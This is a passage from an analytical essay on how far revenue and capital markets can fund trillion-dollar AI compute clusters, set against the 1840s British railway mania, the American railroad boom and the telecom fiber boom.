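These figures annualize recent sales, so they exceed reported revenue when sales are rising. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reported actual revenue equivalent to $40 billion a year. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion amounts to $68 billion a year, up from $5.5 billion a year earlier.

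OpenAI's revenue has fallen behind the trend that Aschenbrenner extended. Landymore (2026) reported in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* that the company's revenue was still running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November, the same as two months before and 20 percent less than it had hoped. From February 2024 to November 2026, OpenAI's revenue doubled about every seven months on average. Anthropic's revenue started far below that trend but caught up with it. It even exceeded the tenfold growth that Amodei had refused to count on, which would have brought it to about $68 billion by the end of October.

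So the revenue forecast was good, but it would have been a poor guide for either company's orders. OpenAI fell short by 20 percent, as in Amodei's example. It didn't go bankrupt, but it had an operating loss of $13.5 billion in the third quarter and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round. Anthropic had too little computing and had to rent more at high prices. Landymore's sources blamed a disappointing new model for OpenAI's flat sales, and Anthropic was growing quickly in the same months. The problem seems to have been how customers divided their spending between developers, which is even harder to predict two years ahead than the size of the market.

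### A ceiling or a speed limit

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and new models, according to Kahn. That was about 60 percent of its revenue, and four times what it spent on computing to serve customers. If a developer kept spending that share of its revenue, its revenue would determine how large a training run it could afford.

A final training run at one percent of US GDP would cost $300 billion. Cotra guessed that a whole project costs two to ten times as much as its final run, so the developer would need a research budget of $600 billion to $3 trillion. To complete the project in a year on 60 percent of its revenue, it would need annual revenue of $1 trillion to $5 trillion. Growing to that level from $81 billion would take the following number of years.

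| Revenue growth per year | Years to $1 trillion | Years to $5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Doubling | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| 50 percent | 6.2 | 10.2 |
| 20 percent | 13.8 | 22.6 |

As long as revenue keeps growing, then, gating only slows the growth of spending. Even Amodei expects it to allow a great deal of spending. He estimated that the industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing in 2026 and that this amount would roughly triple each year, which makes about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At his price of $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, those would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year, or 10 to 15 percent of US GDP. That total covers all developers, and most of it would not go to any single training run. He also finds it hard to imagine that AI revenue won't reach trillions of dollars before 2030.

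Committing money in stages can cap a firm's spending if a larger cluster doesn't bring in enough additional revenue. Suppose a $100 billion cluster earns $500 billion a year and the firm can save 60 percent of this for the next one. It will have $1 trillion in a little over three years. If the $1 trillion cluster then earns $1.5 trillion a year, saving $10 trillion would take 11 years. By then the old cluster would have worn out and competitors would have copied what it produced, so the firm would keep replacing trillion-dollar clusters and never build the next size up.

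Diminishing returns also limit the share of revenue that a firm should put into training. Amodei described a company with $100 billion a year of compute that raises the share it uses for research from 50 to 70 percent. The extra $20 billion would make its model only 1.4 times as large, and he thought the company might do better to serve more customers or hire better engineers. He added that the size of the economy will eventually limit the growth of computing. He thinks AI might raise economic growth to 10 or 20 percent a year, but computing has been growing threefold a year, and it can't keep that pace once it makes up most of economic output.

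### A step that revenue wouldn't fund

Making each stage of spending depend on revenue works badly if most of the payoff comes from crossing a threshold, because sales before the threshold don't show how large the payoff beyond it would be. A firm might see sales of its assistants level off and cancel the cluster that would have crossed the threshold. Strong sales can also mislead, because customers may pay well for a better assistant even when no affordable cluster would cross the threshold.

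Suppose that AI revenue levels off at $100 billion a year and the firm can put $60 billion of it into research computing. Suppose also that a $1 trillion cluster would have a 20 percent chance of producing a $10 trillion payoff. The expected payoff of $2 trillion is twice the cost, which would justify spending 3 percent of GDP on the cluster. But gating the spending on revenue prevents this, because the firm would need almost 17 years to save the money.

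However, the same step becomes cheaper while the firm waits. With algorithms improving threefold a year and chips by 35 percent, its cost falls to about $100 billion in about 20 months, by which time the firm would have saved that much. If only chips improved, the firm would have to wait a little under four and a half years, and the step would cost about $265 billion. Gating would delay transformative AI in both cases, but the cluster that produced it would cost less than one percent of GDP.

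Competitors may also invest during those 20 months. The largest technology companies can draw on profits from other businesses, so they depend less on AI revenue. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution* (Ma, 2026) reported in February that Amazon planned $200 billion of capital expenditure for the year. Even Amazon would need five years at that rate to pay for a $1 trillion cluster, and it would have to neglect its other customers. To build one within two years, a company would have to persuade investors or a government to fund it before sales had shown the payoff.

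## How much capital markets can finance

A company that can't wait for AI revenue to fund a larger cluster has to raise the money some other way. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh 2026), a September paper for the Brookings Institution, estimates that one gigawatt of AI data center costs about $41 billion. For a 0.2-gigawatt campus, the building costs $2.2 billion, extra power infrastructure $0.4 billion, and chips and other computing equipment $5.6 billion. At that price, $1 trillion buys about 24 gigawatts. Aschenbrenner expected it to buy 100 gigawatts, which would now cost about $4.1 trillion.

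Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to complete 183 gigawatts in the United States by 2032 and another 118 later. That would cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of 3.6 percent of US GDP a year, a larger share than the railroads took. His estimate in March 2026 was $8.2 trillion, or 2.8 percent. A later model from his business school allows for cancellations and comes to nearly $9 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026). Goldman Sachs, working from forecasts of Nvidia's sales, projects AI capital expenditure of $765 billion in 2026 and $1.6 trillion in 2031. All these figures measure what companies plan to build or buy, which may be more than customers will pay for.

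### Cash flow and bonds

Operating cash flow is the money a company's business brings in after running costs. Managers can spend it without persuading a lender, so the hyperscalers paid for most of their data centers with it and carried less debt than other companies. Their capital expenditure rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh reports projections of over $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time.

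The next source is bonds. Bond buyers lend to the whole company, so they care more about whether its combined businesses can pay the interest than about whether one cluster succeeds. According to Chicago Booth, the hyperscalers sold about $28 billion of bonds a year between 2020 and 2024 and about $120 billion in 2025. They passed the 2025 total in the first half of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects $420 billion in 2027.

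Bond buyers have begun to resist new AI debt. BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reports that portfolio managers are worried about how many more bonds are coming and whether the data centers will earn a good return, not about default. They are reconsidering how much of their portfolios to put into the companies issuing this debt. Alphabet had to offer a large concession to complete a sale in August, while buyers competed for the bonds of ordinary industrial and financial companies.

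The price of insurance against default also rose, especially for hyperscalers with lower credit ratings, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Index funds are less selective because they generally buy bonds in proportion to the amount outstanding. Hedgeweek's *AI debt boom raises concentration risks for passive bond investors* reports that AI borrowing is increasing these funds' exposure to technology companies.

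If one company financed a $1 trillion cluster entirely with bonds over two years, it would have to sell $500 billion of bonds a year. That is more than Goldman expects all the hyperscalers together to sell in 2027, and more than a sixth of what all American companies were borrowing through bonds in 2026.

### Leases and joint ventures

A company can also rent a data center that somebody else builds. Lenders to such a project want a tenant with a strong credit rating and a long lease, because the rent repays the loan. OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit rating in March 2026, so they mostly got computing power through the hyperscalers, whose creditworthiness lenders trusted.

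Meta used this method for Hyperion, a site of about two gigawatts. It sold 80 percent of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 against assets of about $30 billion. The lenders wanted a steady income until 2049, but Meta wanted to be able to leave if the technology changed. Under the compromise Van Nieuwerburgh describes in his March draft, Meta takes up to five four-year leases, starting in 2029. If it leaves early, the venture sells the property, and Meta pays any shortfall below a guaranteed price.

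The debt pays 6.58 percent, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. The difference comes to more than $5 billion over the life of the deal. In return, Meta keeps the debt off its balance sheet, which helps protect its credit rating and share price. Moody's, a credit rating agency, found that the hyperscalers had $970 billion of lease commitments, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets. BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing."

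The projects have little income to spare after debt payments. In *史上最大投资潮*, a Chinese account of a Brookings podcast, 许 puts Hyperion's income at about 1.15 times its debt payments. If income fell by more than 13 percent, the lenders would depend on Meta's guarantee. 许 puts the debt in similar structures at about $1.4 trillion and says banks hold roughly half.

Leasing works best for the parts of a cluster that last. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that buildings and power for two gigawatts would cost about $26 billion and the computing equipment another $56 billion. Hyperion's $30 billion therefore probably covers few of the chips. Some companies are exploring loans secured on chips, much as airlines lease aircraft, but chips lose their value much sooner than aircraft.

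The buildings and power for the trillion-dollar cluster would cost about $320 billion. Lenders commonly cover 70 to 80 percent of the cost of such property, which here would be $220 billion to $250 billion. The company would still have to raise at least three quarters of the cluster's total cost elsewhere.

### Private credit

Private credit funds lend directly to companies and usually hold the loans until the borrower repays them. Their investors commit money for several years, so the funds can wait for a building site to become a working data center. They accept risks that bond buyers tend to avoid, such as construction delays, but they want a high interest rate and contracts written for the particular project.

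*Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), found that private credit to AI companies had grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion. The loans carried interest rates about 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark and lasted 4.7 years on average, both close to the figures for other private credit. They thought the total might reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. Morgan Stanley expected private credit to provide $800 billion for data centers between 2025 and 2028. Even that is less than the cost of one $1 trillion cluster, and all private credit funds together manage only about $2.2 trillion.

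Morgan Stanley also expected only about $200 billion of corporate debt over the same period, but hyperscalers had already issued more than that by mid-2026. Companies can evidently switch between sources of funding when one is cheaper or quicker, so forecasts for any single source are unreliable.

### New shares

A company that sells shares doesn't have to repay the money, but its existing owners give up part of the business. Aldasoro and colleagues thought selling new shares was a poor way to pay for data centers in early 2026, because AI share prices were volatile and companies could sell new shares only at certain times.

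Buyers of new shares need to believe the project is worth more than it costs. Suppose a company worth $4 trillion raises $1 trillion for a cluster that investors value at only $0.5 trillion. The company is then worth $4.5 trillion, and its original owners hold 80 percent of it, or $3.6 trillion, so they have lost $0.4 trillion before construction begins.

Shares are nevertheless the natural way to finance a small chance of an enormous payoff. If a project has a 20 percent chance of success and leaves nothing when it fails, a lender with no other claim on the borrower would have to be repaid five times the loan on success to break even. A shareholder doesn't have to negotiate such a repayment, because the shares rise in value with the payoff.

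This difference also means that lenders and shareholders could both be right about AI companies. Lenders charge these companies about as much as they charge other private borrowers, while share prices imply extraordinary profits. Aldasoro and colleagues conclude that either lenders are underestimating the risk or shareholders are overestimating the profits. But a lender gains nothing from extraordinary profits, so it cares only about the cases in which the company can't pay.

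### What a cluster has to earn

Whoever provides the money, the cluster has to bring in enough revenue to pay them. Let K be the cost of the cluster, T its working life in years, O its yearly operating cost and r the return that investors require. Yearly revenue then has to be at least

K/T + O + r × K.

For a $1 trillion cluster with a five-year life and a 10 percent return, recovering the purchase cost takes $200 billion a year and the return adds $100 billion. The cluster therefore has to earn $300 billion a year before operating costs, more than twice the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026. The formula slightly overstates the requirement because it applies the return to the full $1 trillion even after the owner has recovered part of it. Equal yearly payments, as on a mortgage, would be $264 billion. With a four-year life and a 15 percent return, the simple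 formula gives $400 billion.

Applying the formula to the whole $10.3 trillion buildout gives $3.1 trillion a year before operating costs. *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* (Brown, 2026) reports Van Nieuwerburgh's own figure of $3.7 trillion a year, or roughly 9 percent of GDP, for a 10 percent return. In November 2025 JPMorgan calculated that $650 billion a year would be enough, according to Tom's Hardware, but it assumed that the revenue would continue forever and counted investment only through 2030. *AI spending is racing toward $1.5T a year* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports an estimate of $6 trillion a year by 2031.

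These amounts are large but smaller than the world's $50 trillion wage bill. If AI companies could charge 10 percent of the wages for the work they automated, they would have to automate $37 trillion of work a year to earn $3.7 trillion. If they could charge half, they would need to automate $7.4 trillion. Investors who expect the buildout to be profitable must expect either very broad automation or prices that stay high.

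### What the spending implies about companies' beliefs

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, work backward from the hyperscalers' investment to the rise in productivity that would let it break even. In their model, the output of the AI sector is

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3),

where K is now the sector's whole stock of capital and z is its productivity. Companies add capital until the last dollar's worth earns just enough to cover wear and the return that investors require. The amount of capital they want is proportional to z. If productivity rises m-fold, they want m times as much.

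The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022. Wachter and Wachter assume that this only replaced old equipment, a quarter of which wears out each year, so the companies owned $620 billion of capital. After an m-fold rise in productivity, their investment over four years, as a multiple of that $620 billion, is

0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75 × m.

The first term is the investment needed to replace one year's wear, the second is the investment needed to expand the stock, and the third is the investment needed to maintain the larger stock for three more years. Actual and forecast investment from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, about four times the starting capital, which gives an m of 2.7. More than two fifths of that investment is an estimate for 2027, a year for which no company had issued formal guidance.

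Wachter and Wachter then give AI an even chance of another 2.7-fold jump in 2029, and again in 2030.

| Further jumps | Probability | AI capital after 2030 | Investment needed each year to maintain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 percent | $1.8 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| One | 50 percent | $4.7 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
| Two | 25 percent | $12.8 trillion | $3.2 trillion |

With no further jump, AI adds 5 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030 and makes up 8 percent of the economy. With two further jumps, it adds 58 points and makes up 39 percent, although the paper's introduction gives the extra growth as about 40 points.

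In the first case, the companies were right to build everything they planned through 2027, but yearly investment falls to little more than half the $755 billion forecast for 2026. Investment stays far above one percent of GDP only if AI keeps making large advances. If it makes two such advances, replacing old equipment alone costs about a tenth of today's GDP every year.

The method measures what companies believe, and they may be wrong. Wachter and Wachter point out that managers can share excessive optimism and that racing can inflate investment. To test how much racing matters, they repeat the calculation as though each company expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity is 2-fold for Amazon, 2.5-fold for Meta, 3.1-fold for Alphabet, 3.6-fold for Microsoft and 6.1-fold for Oracle. This test only partly answers the objection, because the figures would also be high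 if every company expected to win the same customers.

The model also assumes that investors worldwide will supply any amount of capital at a fixed rate of return. This simplification was reasonable when the hyperscalers spent their own cash, but it is harder to defend for 2027, given the terms bond buyers now want.

### The case that the boom can't last

Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters that outside capital lets the industry build ahead of demand, and that oversupply and a price collapse would come "sooner or later," as in every real estate cycle. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, an American research organization, calls the stock market bubbly. He says that if share prices fell, households would feel poorer and spend less, and companies would cut their orders for data centers. Fragile financing could worsen the damage, he adds, though he finds that harder to assess.

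The links between AI companies contribute to that fragility. Chip designers, cloud companies and AI developers are one another's suppliers, customers and sometimes investors, so trouble at one can spread quickly to the others. Data centers have also become a riskier investment. Shares in the companies that own them used to move about half as much as the stock market and now move about as much as the market does. A fund that bought data centers as a safe, steady asset would have reason to want a higher return.

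The evidence on revenue is the most persuasive part of the skeptics' case. To earn $3.7 trillion a year, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to increase their combined sales about 28-fold, which means tripling them three years in a row. Other companies will earn some of the total, and Anthropic's sales grew much faster than that in 2026, but OpenAI's stopped growing that autumn. High share prices are weaker evidence, because prices would be high before either a collapse or a real transformation of the economy.

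许 reports that Van Nieuwerburgh doesn't conclude that AI is a bubble and thinks it too early to speak of a danger to the whole financial system. His main worry is that nobody can see who would bear the losses. Some lenders may also check projects less carefully because they plan to sell the loans.

If the boom is a bubble, markets are already financing more than the expected payoff justifies, and a forecaster who assumed that investors were rational would underestimate how much spending markets will finance. After a collapse, the same forecaster might overestimate it, because investors who had lost money could refuse to fund even good projects for years.

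### Interest rates and crowding out

Unless people save more or foreigners lend more, money spent on data centers reduces investment in things like houses and factories, which economists call crowding out. Brown notes that the hyperscalers compete for funds with home buyers and the US government, which borrows about $2 trillion a year. All private investment in American buildings, equipment and software totals about $5.5 trillion a year, so crowding out gets worse as AI spending rises as a share of GDP.

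| AI investment as a share of GDP | Amount per year | Share of private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | $0.3 trillion | 5 percent |
| 3.6 percent | $1.1 trillion | 20 percent |
| 10 percent | $3 trillion | 55 percent |

If AI spending reached 10 percent of GDP and total investment stayed the same, other investment would have to fall by about half. This estimate is rough because the hyperscalers also build abroad and import much of their equipment.

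Higher interest rates normally discourage borrowers before that happens, but they have little effect on AI investment. Chips wear out or become obsolete so quickly that most of their yearly cost is depreciation. If the required return rose from 10 to 12 percent, the yearly revenue needed to cover a $1 trillion cluster would rise by 7 percent, from $300 billion to $320 billion. If 30-year mortgage rates rose from 6 to 8 percent, payments would rise by 22 percent, so home buyers would drop out well before AI companies did.

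The American economy already looks somewhat like this. The IMF (2026) described a two-speed expansion, in which AI-intensive sectors grew quickly while construction, manufacturing and other industries sensitive to interest rates fell behind. Tariffs and other causes may also have contributed, so crowding out needn't explain all of the difference. Van Nieuwerburgh likewise thinks that higher rates won't deter developers much, because they are so eager to build.

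Investors may also demand a higher return for taking risk. In Wachter and Wachter's model, the safe interest rate rises by about half a percentage point and the extra return on shares rises by three. Together, these increases would add $35 billion to the yearly revenue that the trillion-dollar cluster needs. That alone wouldn't stop a company that expected a payoff several times the cost. The stronger limit is how much investors will put into one company, whatever return it offers.

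### Total investment, one company and one run

The hyperscalers' forecast capital expenditure for 2026 equals about 2.4 percent of US GDP, so capital markets don't limit the industry's total investment to one percent of GDP. They limit a single company much more. A company worth $4 trillion, with yearly operating cash flow of $165 billion, as Alphabet had in 2025, might pay for a $1 trillion cluster over two years as follows.

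| Source | Amount | What it would require |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | $330 billion | All of it for two years |
| Bonds | $250 billion | 30 percent of all hyperscaler bond sales at the pace forecast for 2027 |
| Loans on buildings and power | $240 billion | Lenders covering 75 percent of the cost |
| New shares | $180 billion | Selling about 4 percent of the enlarged company |

These amounts are illustrative, but each looks just about possible. The company would borrow $490 billion, or 12 percent of its market value. Cotra guessed that a large technology company could borrow 10 to 50 percent of its market value for one venture, so this is near the bottom of that range. If the cluster earned nothing, the company could still repay the debt with about three years of cash flow from its other businesses. Lenders would probably insist on that assurance, which an AI developer without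 other businesses couldn't offer.

No company could finance a $10 trillion cluster. That is about what Van Nieuwerburgh expects the whole American buildout to cost through 2032.

Investors pay for whole clusters, so markets limit the training run only indirectly. A three-month run accounts for an eighth of a cluster's cost, so a run costing one percent of GDP would need a $2.4 trillion cluster, or a $1.2 trillion cluster if it ran for six months. At late 2026 incomes and share prices, Cotra's one percent is therefore near the most that the largest companies could finance for a single run, even though the industry as a whole spends far more.

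That limit would rise with the companies' cash flow and share prices, and both would rise if AI began to earn trillions of dollars. Before then, several companies could share the cost of one cluster, but they would have to agree on who got to use the model.

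## What the railway and telecom booms show

In the 1840s private investors paid for most of Britain's railway network. Almost all the money came from individuals, and the government ordered none of the building. At the peak in 1847 investors spent £44 million, or 7.3 percent of GDP, more than twice what the country spent on its military. In *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets*, Odlyzko (2010) calls this boom, the Railway Mania, "by many measures the greatest technology mania in history." Later booms in American railroads and fiber-optic cable were smaller relative to the economy but still ended in bankruptcies.

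### Shares bought in installments

A British railway company needed an act of Parliament, because only Parliament could force landowners along the route to sell. The promoters advertised in newspapers for investors, who paid a small deposit per share. If Parliament approved the line, the company called for the rest of the money over several years of construction.

Small deposits magnified gains and losses. Suppose a £50 share required a £5 deposit, with £45 to pay later. If investors came to expect the fully paid share to be worth £55, the partly paid share was worth £10, twice the deposit. If they expected it to be worth only £45, the partly paid share was worth nothing. Campbell (2013), in *Deriving the railway mania*, argues that partly paid shares amplified the boom because investors could back many schemes at once, and that later calls for money pushed prices down.

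*Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015) reports that promoters were preparing an estimated 1,263 new railways by the autumn of 1845. Odlyzko's figures suggest that an average project cost about £0.5 million, so building them all would have cost more than Britain produced in a year. Parliament rejected many, but in 1846 it still approved 4,538 miles of line, compared with about 2,400 miles open the year before.

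Share prices began to fall that autumn, before most of the building had started.

| Year | Railway spending | Share of GDP | Share of all British investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | £5 million | 1.0 percent | 17 percent |
| 1845 | £13 million | 2.4 percent | 28 percent |
| 1846 | £30 million | 5.2 percent | 43 percent |
| 1847 | £44 million | 7.3 percent | 50 percent |
| 1848 | £33 million | 5.7 percent | 47 percent |
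| 1849 | £25 million | 4.2 percent | 41 percent |
| 1850 | £13 million | 2.5 percent | 28 percent |

Railway companies did four fifths of the decade's spending after 1845, while their shares were losing value. Shareholders had already committed to further payments, and a half-built line earned nothing. If a line had cost £600,000 so far and needed another £400,000, finishing it made sense as long as the completed line would be worth more than £400,000, even at a large loss on the full £1 million. Paying in stages protects investors only if they can stop partway and still have something useful.

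Investment outside railways rose during the boom, from about £25 million in 1844 to £44 million in 1847, as total investment went from 6 to 15 percent of GDP. An economy can therefore fund a very large boom by investing more overall, without cutting other investment, at least for a few years, though there was also a financial panic in 1847.

### Checking the 40 percent figure

Situational Awareness puts British railway investment from 1841 to 1850 at about 40 percent of GDP and converts this to $11 trillion for the United States. Odlyzko's yearly estimates add up to £180 million, which is 34 percent of GDP in an average year of that decade, or 39 percent of GDP in 1842 or 1843, when it was lowest. The 40 percent figure is therefore somewhat high but defensible. However, it compares ten years of spending with one year of output, and railway investment averaged only 3.4 percent of GDP a year.

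Other estimates differ mainly in which years they count. In a separate paper, Odlyzko puts the boom at 15 to 20 percent of GDP, roughly the total for the three heaviest years, 1846 to 1848. Campbell and Turner cite 5.7, 6.7 and 4.7 percent for those years. Both sets of yearly figures peak in 1847, at about 7 percent.

### What shareholders lost and the country kept

British government bonds paid about 3 percent at the time, and investors thought 5 percent a good normal return on shares. Railway investors hoped for 10 percent, which a few lines had earned before the boom. In 1847, average dividends reached 7.0 percent of the capital invested, but by the end of 1850 they had fallen to 2.7 percent. By then, share prices had fallen about two thirds from their peak. The novelist Charlotte Brontë owned shares in the York and North Midland Railway that had started at £50, risen to £120 and fallen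 to £20. Before counting dividends, an original buyer had lost 60 percent and someone who bought at the peak had lost 83 percent.

The new lines did much worse than these averages suggest. Campbell and Turner cite an estimate that in 1850 the York and North Midland earned 10.1 percent on its pre-boom lines and lost 0.3 percent on the rest. A company that looked only at its average return would have kept building, even though its newer lines were losing money.

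Competition helps explain why companies built such lines. In 1843 the London and South Western Railway had a monopoly on the route between London and Southampton. By 1850 three rivals had built extensions that let passengers avoid much or all of its line, in one case by traveling only about eight miles farther. Campbell and Turner compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which the companies would have done best if none had expanded, but each had reason to expand once the others did. They find that a company that did not expand while others did would have faced even more competition, and that larger companies earned higher returns in 1850. The second finding is tentative because it rests on full-year profits for only 17 companies.

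Passengers gained from this competition. Passenger numbers rose by 180 percent during the 1840s, while passenger revenue rose by only 109 percent, partly because average fares fell in every class. The network grew from about 2,000 miles in 1843 to 6,600 in 1850. In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways "an honour to our age and country" but, commercially, "great failures."

The traffic eventually came, but revenue per mile fell from about £2,500 in 1845 to £1,830 in 1848 and did not recover until 1856. By the 1860s, Britain would probably have lost several percent of its national income each year without railways. However, much of that benefit came from the main routes, many of which were open before the boom. The lines added after 1843 mostly served less populated districts or duplicated older routes, so they probably produced less benefit per pound spent.

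An earlier British boom, the railway mania of the 1830s, ended much better for investors. *This time is different* (Odlyzko 2010) describes it as wildly speculative but profitable. Spending peaked at about 2 percent of GDP in 1838, after share prices had collapsed, and the finished lines earned more than other investments. A fall in share prices is therefore poor evidence that a boom has built too much. Investors in the 1840s remembered that the doubters had been wrong, but the success of one boom is poor evidence that the next will succeed.

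### American railroads and the crash of 1873

American railroads relied much more on debt. Bonds paid for over three quarters of their construction, according to Ahamed's *I won a Pulitzer for explaining the Great Depression* (2026). The network doubled from 35,000 to 70,000 miles between 1865 and 1872, and spending peaked at $400 million a year, or nearly 5 percent of GDP. Many companies built competing lines or lines through thinly populated country. By the fall of 1872, barely 100 of the 350 companies were paying dividends.

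The most ambitious project was the Northern Pacific, a line from Lake Superior to the Pacific coast. The banker Jay Cooke promised to raise $100 million for it. Ahamed says this would be over $1 trillion today, relative to the world economy. But by his own figures for railroad spending, it was about 1.2 percent of American GDP, which would be about $370 billion today.

Cooke was the country's most prominent banker and had sold $2 billion of government bonds during the Civil War. But war between France and Prussia had made European investors more cautious, and by the start of 1873 he had raised only $14 million. He began lending the railroad money that his bank's depositors could withdraw at any time. In September his main creditors refused to lend him more, and the bank closed.

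The New York Stock Exchange stopped trading for ten days. Within two years, a third of the country's railroad bonds had stopped paying interest and almost no new lines were being built. *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that more than 100 railroads went bankrupt and that a five-year depression followed. Two smaller booms later also ended in busts, but the railroads remained central to American growth for half a century.

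Building stopped sooner in America than in Britain, perhaps partly because of how companies raised money. British companies could call on shareholders who had already promised to pay, whereas American companies had to keep finding new bond buyers. For a forecaster, the method of financing matters as much as the size of the boom, because it determines whether spending continues once investors lose confidence.

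### The telecom fiber boom

In the late 1990s American telecom companies laid huge amounts of fiber-optic cable because they expected internet traffic to grow very fast. A popular claim was that traffic doubled every 100 days, or grew almost thirteenfold a year. In 2000 executives at UUNET, the internet arm of the telecom company WorldCom, were predicting growth of a millionfold or more within five years. Traffic had doubled about every 100 days for a short time in the mid-1990s, but by the end of the decade it was roughly doubling each year. Over three years, traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 2,000-fold, compared with eightfold if it doubles every year.

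Estimates of spending in the telecom boom depend on what they include. Odlyzko puts the cost of new long-distance fiber networks in the United States at around $100 billion, or one percent of one year's GDP. Capital expenditure by listed telecom service companies, which covers much more than long-distance cable, rose from $47 billion in 1995 to a peak of $121 billion in 2000, or about 1.2 percent of GDP. Aschenbrenner's total of nearly $1 trillion for 1996 to 2001, in 2024 dollars, averages roughly one percent of GDP a year. Ahamed cites a rise in information technology investment from 3 to nearly 5 percent of GDP, but that category includes computers and software that businesses would have bought anyway.

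The builders borrowed heavily and competed for traffic that was growing much more slowly than they had planned, so prices collapsed. WorldCom and the undersea cable operator Global Crossing both filed for bankruptcy in 2002. That year only 2.7 percent of the fiber was in use. This figure exaggerates the waste, because digging the trench is the expensive part and extra strands add little to the cost. Better equipment had also let each strand carry far more data, so companies needed fewer strands.

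Investors who bought the bankrupt networks cheaply could profit at prices that had ruined the builders. Streaming video and cloud computing later relied on the networks' capacity. *The Capex Cycle* (2026), a research note comparing the telecom and AI booms, concludes that the original case for fiber was right, but demand arrived too late for the companies that had borrowed to meet it.

### How the booms compare

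The table shows each boom's peak year of spending. The firm counts are rough because many planned companies never built anything and others merged.

| Boom | Peak spending, share of GDP | Number of firms | Life of the assets | What investors earned | What the public gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways, 1830s | 2.1 percent (1838) | 59 new lines approved | Decades | More than on other investments | The main routes |
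| British railways, 1840s | 7.3 percent (1847) | 1,263 lines proposed in 1845 | Decades | Dividends of 2.7 percent in 1850; shares down by two thirds | A network three times as long, with lower fares |
| American railroads, 1865–1873 | Nearly 5 percent (early 1870s) | About 350 | Decades | Default on a third of bonds | A national network |
| American telecoms, 1996–2001 | About 1.2 percent (2000) | Dozens | Decades for cable, years for electronics | Heavy losses and many bankruptcies | Cheap internet capacity |

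Peak American railroad spending is particularly uncertain. *Are We Being Railroaded by AI?*, an investor's blog post, puts it at 6 percent of GDP, while Ahamed puts it at nearly 5 percent.

Van Nieuwerburgh compares average yearly spending over whole booms. His historical estimates changed considerably between the March and September 2026 drafts. 许 gives the September figures for canals and electrification.

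| American boom | March draft | September draft |
|---|---|---|
| Canals | not included | 0.66 percent |
| Railroads | 2.4 percent | 2.24 percent |
| Electrification | 1.1 percent | about 0.5 percent |
| Telecom and fiber | 0.8 percent | 1.10 percent |
| AI, 2025–2032 (projected) | 2.8 percent | 3.63 percent |

According to EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), Van Nieuwerburgh said he had assembled the historical figures on different bases. He also thought the railroad figure might be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock. Electrification ranked above telecoms in the first draft and below it in the second. AI ranked first in both, but its figure is a forecast of spending that companies could still cancel.

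The comparison also leaves out Britain, where railway spending averaged 3.8 percent of GDP a year from 1843 to 1850, slightly more than the average Van Nieuwerburgh projects for AI over eight years. His forecast would make AI the largest infrastructure boom in American history, but there is precedent for a private boom of that size.

*What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI* (Warren and Gildea, 2026) surveys some 200 technology booms that required a physical buildout. Three quarters ended in a bust, with share prices typically falling 58 percent within three years of their peak. Early investors could still come out ahead, since a share that had tripled before falling that far would be worth a quarter more than at the start. Warren and Gildea see AI as better placed, because past busts followed building ahead of paying customers, whereas they estimate that AI revenue covers 143 percent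 of the yearly cost of the data centers now in service.

### What a bubble can pay for

Some people see bubbles as useful because they fund things that society needs but investors would otherwise reject. The argument relies on most innovators capturing only a small share of the value they create. Suppose a railway costs £1 million to build and would be worth £1.5 million to the country, of which its shareholders would receive only £0.6 million. Shareholders who knew this wouldn't build it. If they wrongly expected to receive £1.2 million, they would build it and lose £0.4 million, but the country as a whole would be £0.5 million better off.

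The same optimism also leads investors to fund bad projects. If they spent another £1 million on a duplicate line that produced only £0.2 million in total benefits, the country would lose £0.8 million, more than it had gained from the first line. Britain built both worthwhile and wasteful railways in the 1840s, and nobody has separated the two well enough to say whether the boom's last few hundred miles were worth their cost.

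Historians also disagree about how irrational the investors were. Odlyzko argues that investors could have used reliable traffic data to work out that demand would be too low. Campbell and Turner, in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*, find that very few investors were naive. Railway insiders put in large amounts of their own money and did no better than other experienced investors. Campbell (2012), in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania*, finds that share prices correctly reflected upcoming changes in dividends in the short term but not the longer decline.

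These findings are compatible, because experienced people can judge the next year well even if they misjudge the next ten. If that is what happened, rapid growth in AI revenue could attract more money than the long-run payoff justifies.

A bubble can push spending above what the expected payoff justifies, but only temporarily. The British Parliament approved only 8 miles of new railway in 1850, and the 1873 crash set American railroads back by about five years. Some of the extra spending in a boom reduces spending in later years. Squeezing ten years of AI investment into five could still make transformative AI arrive sooner.

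### Many railways and one cluster
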